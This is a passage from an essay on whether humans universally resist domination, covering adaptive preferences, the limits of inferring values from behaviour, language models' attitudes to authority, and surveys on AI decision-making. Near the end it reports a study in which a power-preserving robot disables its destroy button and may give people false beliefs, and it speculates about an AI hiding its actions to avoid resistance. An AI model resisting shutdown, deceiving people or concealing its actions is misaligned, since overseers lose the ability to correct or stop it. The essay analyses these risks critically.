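The theory does predict, though, that what subordinates say and do should change with the audience. If they sound the same among themselves, when they think nobody above them can hear, the theory is wrong about them. Researchers could test this with private letters and diaries, conversations among friends, or interviews by people from the same group. Even better evidence would be what people do when an overseer is unexpectedly absent, or what they say years after they have got away, when they have nothing left to fear. List experiments, which pollsters use to get round preference falsification, could test the prediction in a large sample.

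In the 1930s the Federal Writers' Project, a US government programme, interviewed people who had once been enslaved. Two of its interviewers in Charleston happened to visit the same old woman, Susan Hamlin. She spoke warmly of her former owner to Jessie Butler, who was white. She told Augustus Ladson, who was Black, about brutal whippings and the screams of families as slaveholders sold their relatives away. The two interviewers may have chosen and edited her words differently, but seventy years after slavery ended she still seems to have been careful about what she told a white visitor.

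Hamlin is one person, and slaves had far more to hide than most subordinates do. Her interviews show that public contentment can be false, but they don't show that it usually is. The Asian American children who worked harder on the puzzles their mothers had chosen were not pretending.

### Preferences that have adjusted

Some people don't resent their low position even in private, because they no longer want anything else. They would pass every test of sincerity, but we would still worry about them.

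The philosopher Jon Elster gave the standard account of adaptive preferences in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox that can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. He argued that an adaptive preference forms without the person choosing it, through a process that relieves the frustration of wanting what they can't have. He contrasted this with deliberately training oneself to want less, as a Stoic might. The fox would presumably want the grapes again if somebody lowered the branch, so the natural test for an adaptive preference is to make the option available and see whether people still turn it down.

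The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen used the idea to argue against measuring welfare by how satisfied people are. His best example comes from a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with fewer than 3% of the widows, although widows in Bengal generally had harder lives. Sen concluded that the widows had learned not to think of their own health as something to complain about.

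In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh who were badly malnourished and had no reliable clean water. They had apparently felt no anger about this until a government programme encouraged them to think about their situation. They then began to press local officials for water, electricity and a health visitor. This looks like a positive result on Elster's test. But the women may have wanted clean water all along and seen no point in saying so until they learned that officials would listen.

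Nussbaum would judge doubtful preferences against a list of things that every human being should be able to do, including having some control over their political and material surroundings. But an outsider with such a list can dismiss anything a poor woman says she wants. Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), warns against treating such women as people who can't think for themselves. A wife who defers to her husband in everything may believe that he deserves it. Or she may have concluded that deferring secures her a home and her sons' support in old age, and that she has no better option. If so, taking this bargain away from her in the name of what she would really want could leave her worse off, and would put her under somebody else's power.

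Khader thinks some preferences are bad enough for the people who hold them that outsiders have reason to be suspicious, but that outsiders should then talk to those people and improve their options. This seems right, and it also produces better evidence. A wife's deference is a much stronger sign that she accepts her position if it continues after she has her own income and somewhere safe to go.

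People who believe the aversion to domination is universal can say that contented subordinates have it too, but that their situation has suppressed it. Sometimes that will be true, but it is only a guess unless somebody changes the situation and sees whether the aversion appears.

### People who choose to obey

Monks and nuns seem to be the clearest counterexample to the claim that all humans resist domination, since they choose to promise obedience. The Rule of St Benedict, which has governed many Western monasteries since the sixth century, describes good monks as wanting an abbot over them. It treats obedience as valuable in itself, as a cure for pride and an imitation of Christ.

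The abbot's power has limits, though. He must consult the whole community, including the youngest, before deciding important matters. A monk who receives an impossible order may explain why he can't carry it out, but must try if the abbot insists. The abbot is also subject to the Rule and, the monks believe, will answer to God for how he treats them. Someone who hated arbitrary power could find this arrangement acceptable. It would still be an overstatement to say that every monk secretly wishes to be free of the abbot.

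Army volunteers also agree to take orders, mostly for the sake of something else, such as pay, comradeship or the defence of their country. They are closer to Haslam and Reicher's engaged followers than to people who like being commanded. Under military law, an officer can't lawfully order a soldier to murder a prisoner or clean the officer's private house. How well these limits work depends on whether soldiers can complain without suffering for it.

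Monks and soldiers enter freely but can't freely leave. Benedict's novices heard the Rule read aloud several times in their first year and could leave at any time until they made their promise, which bound them to stay. A modern soldier usually can't resign before the contract ends, and desertion is a crime. Someone who chose a master may later be dominated, because consent at the start doesn't limit what the master does afterwards.

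On Pettit's account, people are hardly dominated if they can leave at any time and lose little by it, and their staying is then decent evidence that they don't mind. But as with foragers, how much people would lose by leaving matters more than their formal right to go. Modern Catholic orders can release a monk from his vows, but a monk who asks for this at 60 may have no savings, no trade and no friends outside the monastery.

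The participants who played the teacher in Milgram's experiments could quit with almost no consequences, but most of those in his first experiments didn't. Many plainly wanted to, and some argued with the experimenter while they kept pressing the shock switches.

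## What a learner could infer from watching conflicts

A machine that saw only which switches Milgram's participants pressed would conclude that most of them wanted to give strong shocks. It would have missed the trembling and the arguments with the experimenter.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers what an agent wants from what it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and the machine learns to behave in ways that earn a high total score. In the inverse problem, the machine is given the behaviour and has to find a reward function that would explain it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they wanted models of how people and animals learn, and reward functions that would let artificial agents behave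 successfully. Engineers have since used the method to predict how vehicles will move and to guide self-driving cars in unfamiliar places.

A learner, as researchers call such a machine, could use a correct account of what a servant wants to predict what the servant would do without a master. It could instead just copy what people do, but the servant's obedience is no guide to how the servant would act once the master was gone.

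### Many goals fit the same behaviour

Any behaviour fits many reward functions. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) mentions the most extreme, a reward of zero for everything. Someone who cares about nothing has no reason to prefer one action to another, so anything they do fits that reward function.

Other ambiguities are less trivial. Suppose a learner credits a woman with 5 extra points for moving into a headman's village and subtracts them when she leaves or when the record ends. Every plan open to her has the same total as before, so she would behave the same way. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the general theorem that behaviour alone can't rule out adjustments of this kind. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that behaviour also leaves open the reward for situations that people have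 no chance of reaching. If nobody can leave a village, for example, the learner can assign any value to life outside it.

Even with strong assumptions, a learner may get only a wide range for how much someone minds living under a bully. Suppose the learner assumes that a man resists when pL > (1 − p)c, where p is his chance of success, L is how bad living under the bully is for him, and c is the penalty for failing. The learner also knows p and c. On his own, the man has a 0.1 chance of success and faces a penalty of 30, and he submits, so L is at most 270. He could be a devoted follower or hate every day of it. Later he joins a coalition with a 0.8 chance of success and the same penalty, and he resists, so L must be more than 7.5. The learner now knows that he minds something, but L includes lost food, so he may not mind the domination itself.

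Seeing people in varied circumstances therefore helps a learner a lot. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2022 proof that sufficiently different environments let a learner find a reward function that works in new environments, even if it can't identify the true reward function exactly.

Records of conflict may not vary enough for a learner to infer people's goals. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) studies games in which a follower responds to a leader. A learner that sees only one fixed pair of strategies may be unable to recover the follower's exact goals, or even an approximation good enough to predict how the follower would respond to other leaders. A learner could have this problem if it watched only one landlord who always makes the same threat and one tenant who always gives in.

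The learner may also not know what people believe. If the man on his own wrongly thought his chance of success was 0.01, his submission would be compatible with an L of almost 3,000. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) considers observers who don't know how an agent thinks the world works. When circumstances change, they may only be able to list things the agent might do.

### Goals and decision habits

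So far the learner has assumed that people choose sensibly, given what they believe. Armstrong and Mindermann asked what a learner can infer if it doesn't know how rational people are (*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, 2017, presented at NeurIPS 2018).

Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person into two parts. The reward function R is what the person wants, and the planner p is the procedure, sensible or not, that turns those wants into behaviour. The behaviour is the policy π, a list of what the person would do in every situation, so p(R) = π. The learner knows π and has to find both p and R. The first theorem is that for any reward function and any policy, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because there is always a planner that outputs π whatever the reward function is.

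Suppose a villager obeys the headman every day. All of these explanations fit:

- He wants to obey, and he does what he wants.
- He wants to disobey, and he always does the reverse of what he wants.
- He wants nothing, and he obeys out of habit.
- He hates obeying, and he obeys because he reasonably fears a beating.

Watching the villager longer doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume the learner knows his whole policy, including what he would do if the headman fell ill.

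Scientists often choose between theories that fit the evidence equally well by preferring the simpler one, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward function. By this measure, the strange explanations are among the simplest. A program that already produces the villager's behaviour needs only a few more lines to specify that he wants nothing, or that he wants whatever he does. Reversing what he wants takes little more than two minus signs, one on the reward function and one on the planner. A learner therefore can't use simplicity to work out whether the villager loves obeying or hates it.

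The sensible explanation is probably longer, because it has to include the villager's particular fears and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this step without proving it. Their results also depend on the programming language, and they have to exclude as unreasonable any language designed to make the right answer the shortest.

Guessing wrong could do a lot of harm. Whatever a machine decides to do, some reward function fits the villager's behaviour and makes the machine's choice at least half as bad as the worst mistake it could have made.

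Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they reason, which it can't get from observation. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, give an example of such an assumption: someone who is red in the face and shouting insults at you is probably angry, and this is not a good thing.

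Armstrong and Mindermann don't deny that nobody spends all day doing the opposite of what they want. People often agree about each other's motives, and they take this as a sign that people already share the assumptions needed to infer motives from behavior. They say their result is no reason for despair. Other researchers have built particular faults into their models of how people plan, such as a tendency not to look far enough ahead, and estimated people's preferences at the same time.

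In cases of domination, though, the ordinary assumptions are themselves disputed. James Scott would suspect that the villager obeys out of fear. John Jost would allow that the villager may have come to see the headman's rule as fair. A sane person could obey for either reason, and a programmer who builds one of these explanations into the learner has largely decided the answer in advance.

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post that discusses Armstrong and Mindermann's result, compares it with two theories in physics that make identical predictions. A physicist can use either theory with no practical difference, but a machine that acts on a person's preferences would behave very differently depending on which preferences it attributes to him. It would leave a man where he is if it concluded that he loves obeying, and help him get away if it concluded that he hates it.

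Some methods deal with the ambiguity by adopting a convention, such as setting the reward for one action to zero in every situation. If that action is obeying, the learner can find out how much better or worse resisting is for people, but it has assumed that obeying does them no harm. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) describes a simple way to compute a reward function once the researcher has chosen a convention. It also states that the computed reward function may not reflect what the agent wants if the assumed model of behaviour is wrong.

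A machine can predict people's behavior accurately without serving their interests. Gorman and Armstrong simulated video recommendation systems for 150 users, who had preferences and were also susceptible to tricks such as cliffhangers. A system that used information about both, with the sole aim of getting users to finish videos, achieved this about 77% of the time, but on average its users would have been better off doing something else. A system that chose the videos users would like best got them to finish only about 46% of the time, but left them better off. A machine that could predict obedience might similarly use its predictions to make people obey more.

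### The people who never appear in a conflict

Even if a learner has the right assumptions and can recognise when people act on an aversion to domination, it can go wrong by looking only at conflicts.

An attempt to dominate someone becomes a conflict only if somebody resists. A learner that studies only conflicts will therefore find resistance in every case, whether nearly everyone dislikes being dominated or hardly anyone does. Each case also includes somebody trying to dominate, so a careless learner could just as easily conclude that all humans want to rule.

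Imagine two villages, each with 1,000 people who live under a powerful landlord. In the first, 90% of people are averse to being dominated, and 20% of those who are averse resist in a given year. In the second, 50% are averse, and 34.4% of them resist. In both villages, 2% of the people who are not averse resist for other reasons.

| Number of people | Village with 90% averse | Village with 50% averse |
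|---|---|---|
| Averse, and resist | 180 | 172 |
| Not averse, and resist | 2 | 10 |
| Averse, and stay quiet | 720 | 328 |
| Not averse, and stay quiet | 98 | 490 |
| All who resist | 182 | 182 |
| All who resist or leave once leaving is safe | 902 | 510 |

A learner that looks only at conflicts sees 182 people resisting in each village. If it also counts the quiet people, it can calculate a resistance rate, but the rate is 18.2% in both villages.

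The learner can't work out how many people are averse to domination from the rate of resistance alone. If a is the share of people who are averse, q the share of them who resist, and b the share of everyone else who resist, the rate is aq + (1 − a)b. Even if the learner knows that b is 2%, it has one equation with two unknowns. A rate of 18.2% could mean that about 17% of people are averse and all of them resist, that everyone is averse and only 18.2% resist, or anything in between.

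If people can now leave safely, and leaving counts as resistance, every averse person leaves, so q is 1. The resistance rate rises to 90.2% in one village and 51% in the other, and the learner can calculate the correct share of averse people in each.

Real exits are rarely this easy to interpret. If only 60% of the averse people in the 90% village believe that leaving is safe, 54.2% of the village leaves, about the same as in the 50% village. People who have adjusted their wishes to their situation may also stay at first. A learner can overestimate aversion too. If higher wages elsewhere attract 40% of the people in the 50% village who don't mind the landlord, 70% of the village leaves. A learner that still assumes only 2% of these people leave will conclude that 69% of the village is averse. A careful learner would compare exits with and without higher wages, and would look again once the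 first people to leave had settled safely elsewhere.

Somebody also has to record a conflict before a machine can learn from it. *The Democratic Paradox in Large Language Models' Underestimation of Press Freedom* (2025) points out that authoritarian governments suppress critical reporting about their press, which biases the text that AI systems learn from. Records of resistance similarly leave out revolts that governments concealed and many acts that people disguised, as the women of Sedaka did when they kept finding other fields to plant first.

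### What a revolt is about

The learner still has to interpret the conflicts it does see. Tenants who march on their landlord's house may hate being in his power, or they may want lower rents or revenge for a beating. They may support his exiled brother, or their leader may hope to live in the house himself. All these motives can produce the same behaviour during the march. They are easier to tell apart when the tenants get an offer.

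| Motive | Offer that should end the revolt | Offer that should not |
|---|---|---|
| Dislike of subjection | A court that can overrule the landlord, with rents unchanged | Lower rents, with the landlord's powers unchanged |
| Material loss | Lower rents, with the landlord's powers unchanged | A court that leaves rents unchanged |
| Revenge | Punishment for the landlord, and an heir with the same powers | Lower rents and a court, but no punishment |
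| Loyalty to a rival | The brother takes over with the same powers | A court, with the brother still in exile |
| Wish to rule | The rebel leader takes over the estate | A court that can overrule any landlord |

If tenants keep fighting after the landlord lowers their rents, that is fairly good evidence that they have another motive, but if they stop, that is only weak evidence that they don't. Suppose a tenant's coalition has a 0.8 chance of success and he faces a penalty of 30 if it fails. He resists if L, his loss from submitting, is more than 7.5. High rents add 6 to L and being in the landlord's power adds 4, so he joins the revolt. When the landlord lowers the rents, L falls to 4 and the tenant goes home, although he minds the landlord's power as much as before.

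A demand for a court is not conclusive either, because a court also protects tenants against future rent increases, which matters even to someone who cares only about money. Tenants who chose the court even though they expected to be poorer under it would be much better evidence, like the people in the experiments who gave up money to keep a decision.

People in the same revolt can also have different motives. A leader who wins and keeps all the landlord's powers evidently likes having them, but he may have hated being subject to them too. His followers' behaviour afterwards is easier to interpret, because if they turn on him once he acts like the old landlord, they had not fought only out of loyalty to him.

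### Quiet as consent, conflict as harm

A learner that overlooked these problems might conclude that people who stay quiet have consented. In the village where 90% of people are averse, 818 people are quiet, and 720 of them would leave if they safely could. Economists often infer what people prefer from what they choose, an approach called revealed preference. Armstrong and Mindermann accept it as an approximation but warn against taking it too far, because someone who fails to achieve a goal they could have achieved did not necessarily want to fail.

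The mistake gets worse as the landlord becomes more frightening. Suppose he hires thugs, and only 5% of the averse people in that village still dare to resist. The resistance rate falls from 18.2% to 4.7%, and a learner that treats a lack of resistance as consent concludes that the villagers have become happier. If its job is to keep them content, it would count hiring thugs as a success.

Armstrong and Mindermann suggest defining a machine as manipulating or overriding people's preferences when it pushes them into situations where their behaviour serves their own wishes very badly. This definition would cover a machine that tricks people, but it seems less suited to threats, since a villager who gives in to thugs may be making the best choice available.

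Quiet people also aren't always secretly resentful. In the village where half the people are averse, most of the quiet ones (490 of 818) don't mind the landlord.

A learner might also conclude that conflict is the harm to remove. Conflicts injure and kill people, so the learner has good reason to give them a low score. But conflict is rare both where people have nothing to resist and where they are unable to resist, and scoring conflict low makes these two situations look equally good. In the 90% village, opening a safe way out raises the number of people who resist or leave from 182 to 902, so a machine that tried to minimise that number would keep the way out closed. A machine that tried to minimise injuries would have a reason to open it, because people who can leave don't need to fight.

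### What language models learn about authority

Language models learn from text, so they don't have to infer every motive from behaviour. People have written petitions, diaries and memoirs that explain why they rebelled or gave in. Sah Quah's petition is far better evidence that he wanted his freedom than anything a learner could have seen in his years of work for his owners.

But people choose their words for an audience, as Susan Hamlin seems to have done, and some peoples have written far more than others. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that about half of the text on the internet is in English. An uneven sample is a bigger problem for attitudes that vary a lot between peoples. *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a study of 25 populations that differed more in how much they valued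 authority, loyalty and purity than in how much they valued care or equality. In that research, valuing authority means respecting leaders, tradition and social order, which someone can do without accepting a bully.

Haslett and colleagues gave two questionnaires about moral values to ten American and ten Chinese models. All 20 models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. Asking the questions in Chinese, or telling the models that they were Chinese, made only a small difference. Attitudes to authority did not cause the gap. Without the questions about authority, the models' answers were even closer to the American answers relative to the Chinese ones. The questions about caring for others explained much more of the gap.

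*Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) reports, by contrast, that Chinese models accept hierarchy more than American models do, and that the two countries' populations differ in the same way. But it compared the models only on statements where the two groups disagreed, which would make any difference look larger.

Models do better when researchers ask them to imitate people from a particular country, at least on some questions. In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, Luther and Brown (2025) gave eight models a survey with questions about bosses and employees, and asked them to answer as people from six countries. The models scored lower on power distance when they answered as people from democracies than as people from other countries, as we would expect from real surveys. But when they answered as French people, all eight models gave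 answers closer overall to American views than to French ones.

A model's opinions are separate from its knowledge of other people's. *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) tested whether 17 models agreed with authoritarian statements. All of them agreed with a substantial share in questionnaires, but they expressed such views much less often in realistic writing tasks. A simple instruction to be authoritarian made 15 of the 17 much more authoritarian. A company or government that runs a model could therefore change how the model talks about obedience without changing what it has learned about people.

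*Carefully Considering Culture* (Pothugunta and Lalor, 2026) tested whether models can predict what people in a country would say, by comparing the consensus among ten models with the consensus among people in ten countries. On questions about political culture and regimes, the two matched on about 49% of items in five countries with little ethnic diversity, and on about 24% in the other five, which were more diverse. On corruption, they matched on at least 80% in both groups. A match meant the same point on the answer scale, so a near miss counted as a failure. The gap between the two groups of countries could be due to chance. The models also agreed with one another about politics more than the people did.

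*Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (Abels, Fernandez Domingos et al., 2026) found the same excessive agreement in newer models. Its 35 test questions included the World Values Survey's items on strong leaders and army rule. Models given only a country to imitate made larger errors for places such as Ghana than for Britain. Adding descriptions of real respondents' values improved the predictions, most of all for the countries with the largest errors. These errors are averages over all the questions, so predictions about strong leaders may be better or worse. The excessive agreement is a particular problem for a claim about all humans because it can hide people who disagree with the majority in their country.

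Models may also be repeating a country's reputation. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, asked two small models to answer 42 questions from the European Social Survey in the role of real respondents from the 30 countries it covered. Given only a respondent's age and gender, the models produced country averages that had almost no correlation with the real ones. Adding the country's name raised the typical correlation to 0.52. Adding more personal details gave no consistent improvement, and the models could hardly predict differences between people in the same country. Averaging the results of neighbouring countries gave more accurate estimates than the models did. Wang suggests that the models reproduce what people say publicly about a country rather than what its residents report about themselves. If so, models would give deferential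 answers for a country with a reputation for deference, whatever its people thought in private.

These models were much smaller than the best ones now in use, and larger models can predict some kinds of opinion well. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (Powdthavee and Geiger, 2026) tested how well models could predict people's guesses, in 125 countries, about what share of their compatriots would pay to fight climate change. The predictions were typically within about five percentage points, but they were less accurate for poorer countries and those with less internet access.

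Models have a similar weakness when they judge governments. In *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes* (2025), two models matched experts' ratings of democracy almost perfectly for countries where the experts agreed. They did much worse on countries where the experts disagreed, which tended to be poorer and less democratic. GPT-4o rated those countries less democratic than the experts did, and Llama 3.1 rated them more democratic.

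Surveys could correct a model's mistakes about such countries, but only if people there get to answer the relevant questions. Haslett and colleagues could not compare the models with Chinese opinion on political regimes, because the World Values Survey data they used had no Chinese answers to questions about regimes.

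## How people respond to AI in charge, and what an AI could rely on

Nearly all writing on domination concerns human rulers. A machine may not provoke the same reaction, because it doesn't boast, take people's food or seek a headman's status. There is some evidence about how people respond to AI, because many now ask chatbots for advice about their work, relationships and beliefs.

### What people hand over to a chatbot

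For *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues studied 1.5 million conversations that people had with the AI assistant Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. To protect users' privacy, AI models read and rated the conversations. In a test, over 95% of their ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale.

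The researchers call people disempowered to the extent that they have false beliefs about their situation, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their own values. For instance, someone who loves a forest might let an AI write their public comment on a plan to clear it, and the comment might misstate their view. Transcripts rarely show what a user values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. The potential counted as severe if, for example, the AI confirmed a user's delusion or the user let it make decisions in many parts of life.

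Severe potential to distort the user's beliefs was rare, occurring in about one conversation in 1,300 (0.076%), and severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was rarer still. Moderate or severe cases made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software. In a few conversations, users called the AI "Master", asked its permission for everyday decisions and told it that they submitted. Some of these users were role-playing, and in other conversations the user was the master and the AI the servant.

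Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs up more often than average. Ratings were well below average when users had acted on the AI's words in ways that seemed to conflict with their values. Some had sent a partner or relative a message the AI wrote, then regretted it and said things like "it wasn't me". Users who had adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, and most showed no regret.

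The researchers suggest that the high ratings might reflect "a robust human desire to defer", but a user pleased with a ready-made message to a boyfriend may have wanted help with the message rather than someone to obey. People also like flattery, and the AI most often distorted users' beliefs by agreeing with what they already thought. In addition, each rating covers a whole conversation, and only some users leave one.

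Disempowerment in this sense also differs from domination. A chatbot that misleads a user disempowers them, even if they can close the window and never return. But someone whom another person could stop at will isn't disempowered if they are well informed and act on their own values. Sharma and colleagues say that deference isn't disempowering in itself, since children defer to parents and some adults choose to defer. Their study is good evidence that when an AI tells people what to do, many don't object at the time, but it is much weaker evidence about how they would respond to an AI they couldn't get away from.

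### Advice is welcome, final decisions are not

Surveys come closer to that question, though the answers vary greatly with the wording. The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI* and *Democracy and AI* report what people in dozens of countries think. CleanTechnica's *Study Suggests People Trust AI More That Government And Social Media* (2026) adds a figure from the Project's surveys on who should make the actual choice. For the United States, the table uses Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* and Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*.

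| View | Who answered | Share who held it |
|---|---|---|
| I trust AI chatbots more than elected representatives | International | 58% |
| AI could make better decisions for me than my representatives | International | 37% |
| AI should override rules or authorities if it calculates a better outcome | International | 28% |
| An advanced AI should control most public policy, instead of most human lawmakers | Likely US voters aged 18 to 39 | 41% |
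| AI should make the actual choice for me | International | 3.7% |
| AI should make the final decision on hiring, loans or parole without supervision | US adults | Under 10% |

People view AI more favorably when they compare it with politicians than when they judge it alone. The World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* (2019) reported that a quarter of Europeans would prefer AI to make policy decisions, and linked this to disillusionment with democracy. YouGov (2026), which asked about AI alone, found that 23% of Americans had a great deal or a fair amount of trust in AI to make ethical decisions, while 64% had little or none.

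Most people seem to want AI to help with their decisions rather than replace their judgement. In a Collective Intelligence Project survey of 1,103 people in 69 countries, respondents strongly preferred AI over human help in understanding issues and making their own informed choices. In the Rutgers survey of 5,154 American adults, 34% would let AI assist with hiring as long as it didn't make the final decision, and roughly half thought it shouldn't be used at all in such high-stakes decisions.

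The young voters in the Rasmussen Reports poll are an exception, although more of them opposed the proposal (49%) than supported it. The supporters' reasons are hard to know. Like people who support strong leaders, they may have expected the AI to overrule other people, or assumed that voters could take the power back.

Work is where an AI is most likely to have power over someone who can't easily refuse. In the Rutgers survey, 31% of employed adults said their job required them to use AI, and 76% of all respondents wanted employers to disclose when AI evaluates workers or applicants. Disclosure is a modest demand, but people can't object to an AI evaluating them if they don't know about it.

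People's opinions about AI managers are a poor guide to how they would behave under one. A version of Falk and Kosfeld's game could test their behavior. Some agents would learn that a person had set the minimum they must give, others that an AI had set it, and the rest that it was part of the rules. If agents gave as much under the AI's minimum as under one built into the rules, that would suggest people don't resent a machine's control as they resent a person's. Agents could also be offered the chance to pay for a human who can overrule the AI, to see whether they would give up anything to escape its control.

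### Would a helpful machine provoke any resistance?

Even if everyone is averse to being dominated, AI might not trigger that aversion. A machine has no children, so unlike the bullies in Gavrilets's model, it doesn't threaten bystanders' share of the next generation. A chatbot that writes a polite email also doesn't order people around the way Boehm's upstarts do, or knock anyone down like the puppet that toddlers avoided.

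An AI may instead gain prestige by seeming skilled and popular. The philosopher Jeff Sebo, quoted in CleanTechnica, points out that chatbots are always available, focus entirely on one user and answer every question patiently. They can seem neutral even when they express a view that others would dispute. In the same surveys, almost 40% of people thought an AI would weigh their interests more fairly than a person would in a decision affecting daily life, while about 31% preferred a person.

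People may object more to the humans behind an AI than to the AI itself. The CleanTechnica article also reports that people trust AI tools but distrust the companies that build them. Someone could therefore distrust a company and still do whatever its chatbot recommends.

If this is right, resistance would come late. The !Kung mock a successful hunter long before he threatens anybody, but an AI gaining power may mainly seem more useful each month. People might mind its power only after it had refused them something important, and by then they might depend on it. This is speculation, but it matters to anyone relying on the public to notice in time to resist.

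### What each mistake costs

Suppose a city lets an AI allocate public housing and promises to stop using it if residents object. Most residents like the quick replies. Those who lose out may not know that an AI made the decision, or may assume that complaining is useless. After a few years, the officials who used to do the work have left. The city relied mainly on people resisting domination to keep the AI in check, and this safeguard failed even though no one had agreed to be ruled. An AI in this position would be wrong to treat the lack of complaints as permission.

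A correct forecast that people will resist can also do harm, because it gives an AI that seeks control a reason to hide what it is doing or to make resistance harder.

Relying on the value is safer because it doesn't require anyone to protest. An AI that assumes people don't want to be dominated will ask before it takes over a decision. If that assumption is wrong, the AI has bothered someone with an unnecessary question, which is less harmful than wrongly assuming consent and putting someone under its power against their will.

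Let q be the chance that a person minds an AI taking over, D the harm of taking over against their wishes, and k the nuisance of asking first. If asking prevents the harm, it is worth doing when qD is greater than k. If D is 100 times k, the AI should ask whenever there is more than a 1% chance that the person minds. Asking can therefore be worthwhile even if the aversion isn't universal, or even common.

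In an emergency, though, someone could die while an AI waits for permission, and Sharma and colleagues accept that immediate safety should come before empowerment when a user is in acute crisis. Someone who gets 50 requests a day may also approve them all without reading them, so their permission would mean very little. It makes sense for an AI to ask only about decisions that are serious or hard to reverse.

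If 90% of 8 billion people were averse to being dominated, 800 million would not be. The majority's aversion wouldn't entitle it to stop those 800 million from handing their own affairs to an AI, but an AI couldn't use their contentment to justify ruling the other 7.2 billion. A personal AI assistant can treat the two groups differently, but an AI that runs the courts or the tax system has to treat them alike. People therefore need a fair way to decide together about shared institutions, even if they know what percentage of them are averse to domination.

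### An AI that protects people's options

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose an AI that aims to keep people able to achieve a wide range of goals they might have, without trying to work out what they actually want. This design doesn't require knowing whether people mind being dominated.

To measure one person's power, the AI estimates their chance of reaching each possible goal, squares each chance, adds up the squares, and takes the base-2 logarithm of the total. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has a total of 1 + 1 = 2, which is one bit of power. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, has at best a 1/2 chance of reaching any given outcome. Their total is 4 × (1/2)² = 1, which is zero bits. People therefore score higher when their choices reliably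 lead to the outcomes they want.

The next step combines different people's power into the AI's score. A person with W bits of power contributes −2<sup>−W</sup>, so someone with no bits contributes −1, someone with one bit −1/2, and someone with enormous power almost 0. Taking away a person's last choice between two options lowers the score by 1/2. Giving unlimited power to one other person who has one bit raises it by slightly less than 1/2, so the AI would not make that trade.

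The protection is weaker when more people stand to gain. If two others each go from one bit to three, the score rises by 3/4, which is more than the loss. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) multiply W by a number ξ, which was 1 in the example. They show that, in general, one person's last choice is safe from the gains of up to 2<sup>ξ</sup> − 1 others who have one bit each. Whoever sets ξ therefore decides how far the AI may sacrifice one person to the rest. To protect a person's last choice against the gains of 8 billion people, ξ would have to be about 33.

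Some of the resulting behaviour is attractive. In a small simulated world, a robot fetched a key, unlocked a door and moved out of the way in all five training runs, although it didn't know where the human wanted to go. Heitzig and Potham also work out how many times a robot should check an order before doing something irreversible. In one example, where the human makes a mistake 10% of the time, the robot asks for confirmation once. It shouldn't keep asking indefinitely, because never carrying out the human's orders would reduce the human's power.

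The design avoids guessing people's goals, but the AI still needs to model how people would behave if they had a given goal. This model is the planner in Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, and a mistake in it could be serious. For example, an AI that didn't understand a villager's fear of the headman might conclude that the villager could leave whenever he liked, and count him as powerful.

The results about switching the robot off are more troubling. In a simple model with a pause button and a destroy button, Heitzig and Potham find that under most assumptions the robot disables the destroy button, because being destroyed would permanently deprive the human of its help. It usually leaves the pause button working, unless it expects the human to press it too often or to lose too much help. It might also give people false beliefs about each other if that helped them achieve more. Heitzig and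 Potham say it isn't clear that such effects are undesirable, since they occur only when they increase total human power as the AI measures it. On Pettit's account they clearly are, because people who can switch off a robot only when it agrees depend on its goodwill, as a slave depends on the goodwill of a kindly master.

### Is a friendly AI still a master?

The philosopher Robert Sparrow makes this objection to any superintelligent AI, however kind. *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) starts with the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's 1970 remark that if we are lucky, computers might decide to keep us as pets. Sparrow thinks the many researchers who have tried to make sure such an AI would be friendly miss the point, because a friendly AI would still have power over us, as a kind owner does over a pet.

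The argument follows Pettit, who holds that power over people is compatible with their freedom only if they can contest its use. A government has to give citizens reasons, and citizens who reject them need a way to stop it and ultimately to overthrow it. Sparrow considers a superintelligence that always asks people what they want and then does it. It would listen to reasons, but if it could defeat any attempt to restrain it, people would be free only as long as it chose to listen.

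The objection might not apply to an AI designed to be unable to act against our interests. Sparrow doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence. Also, if the AI's fixed idea of our interests turned out to be wrong, nobody could correct it.

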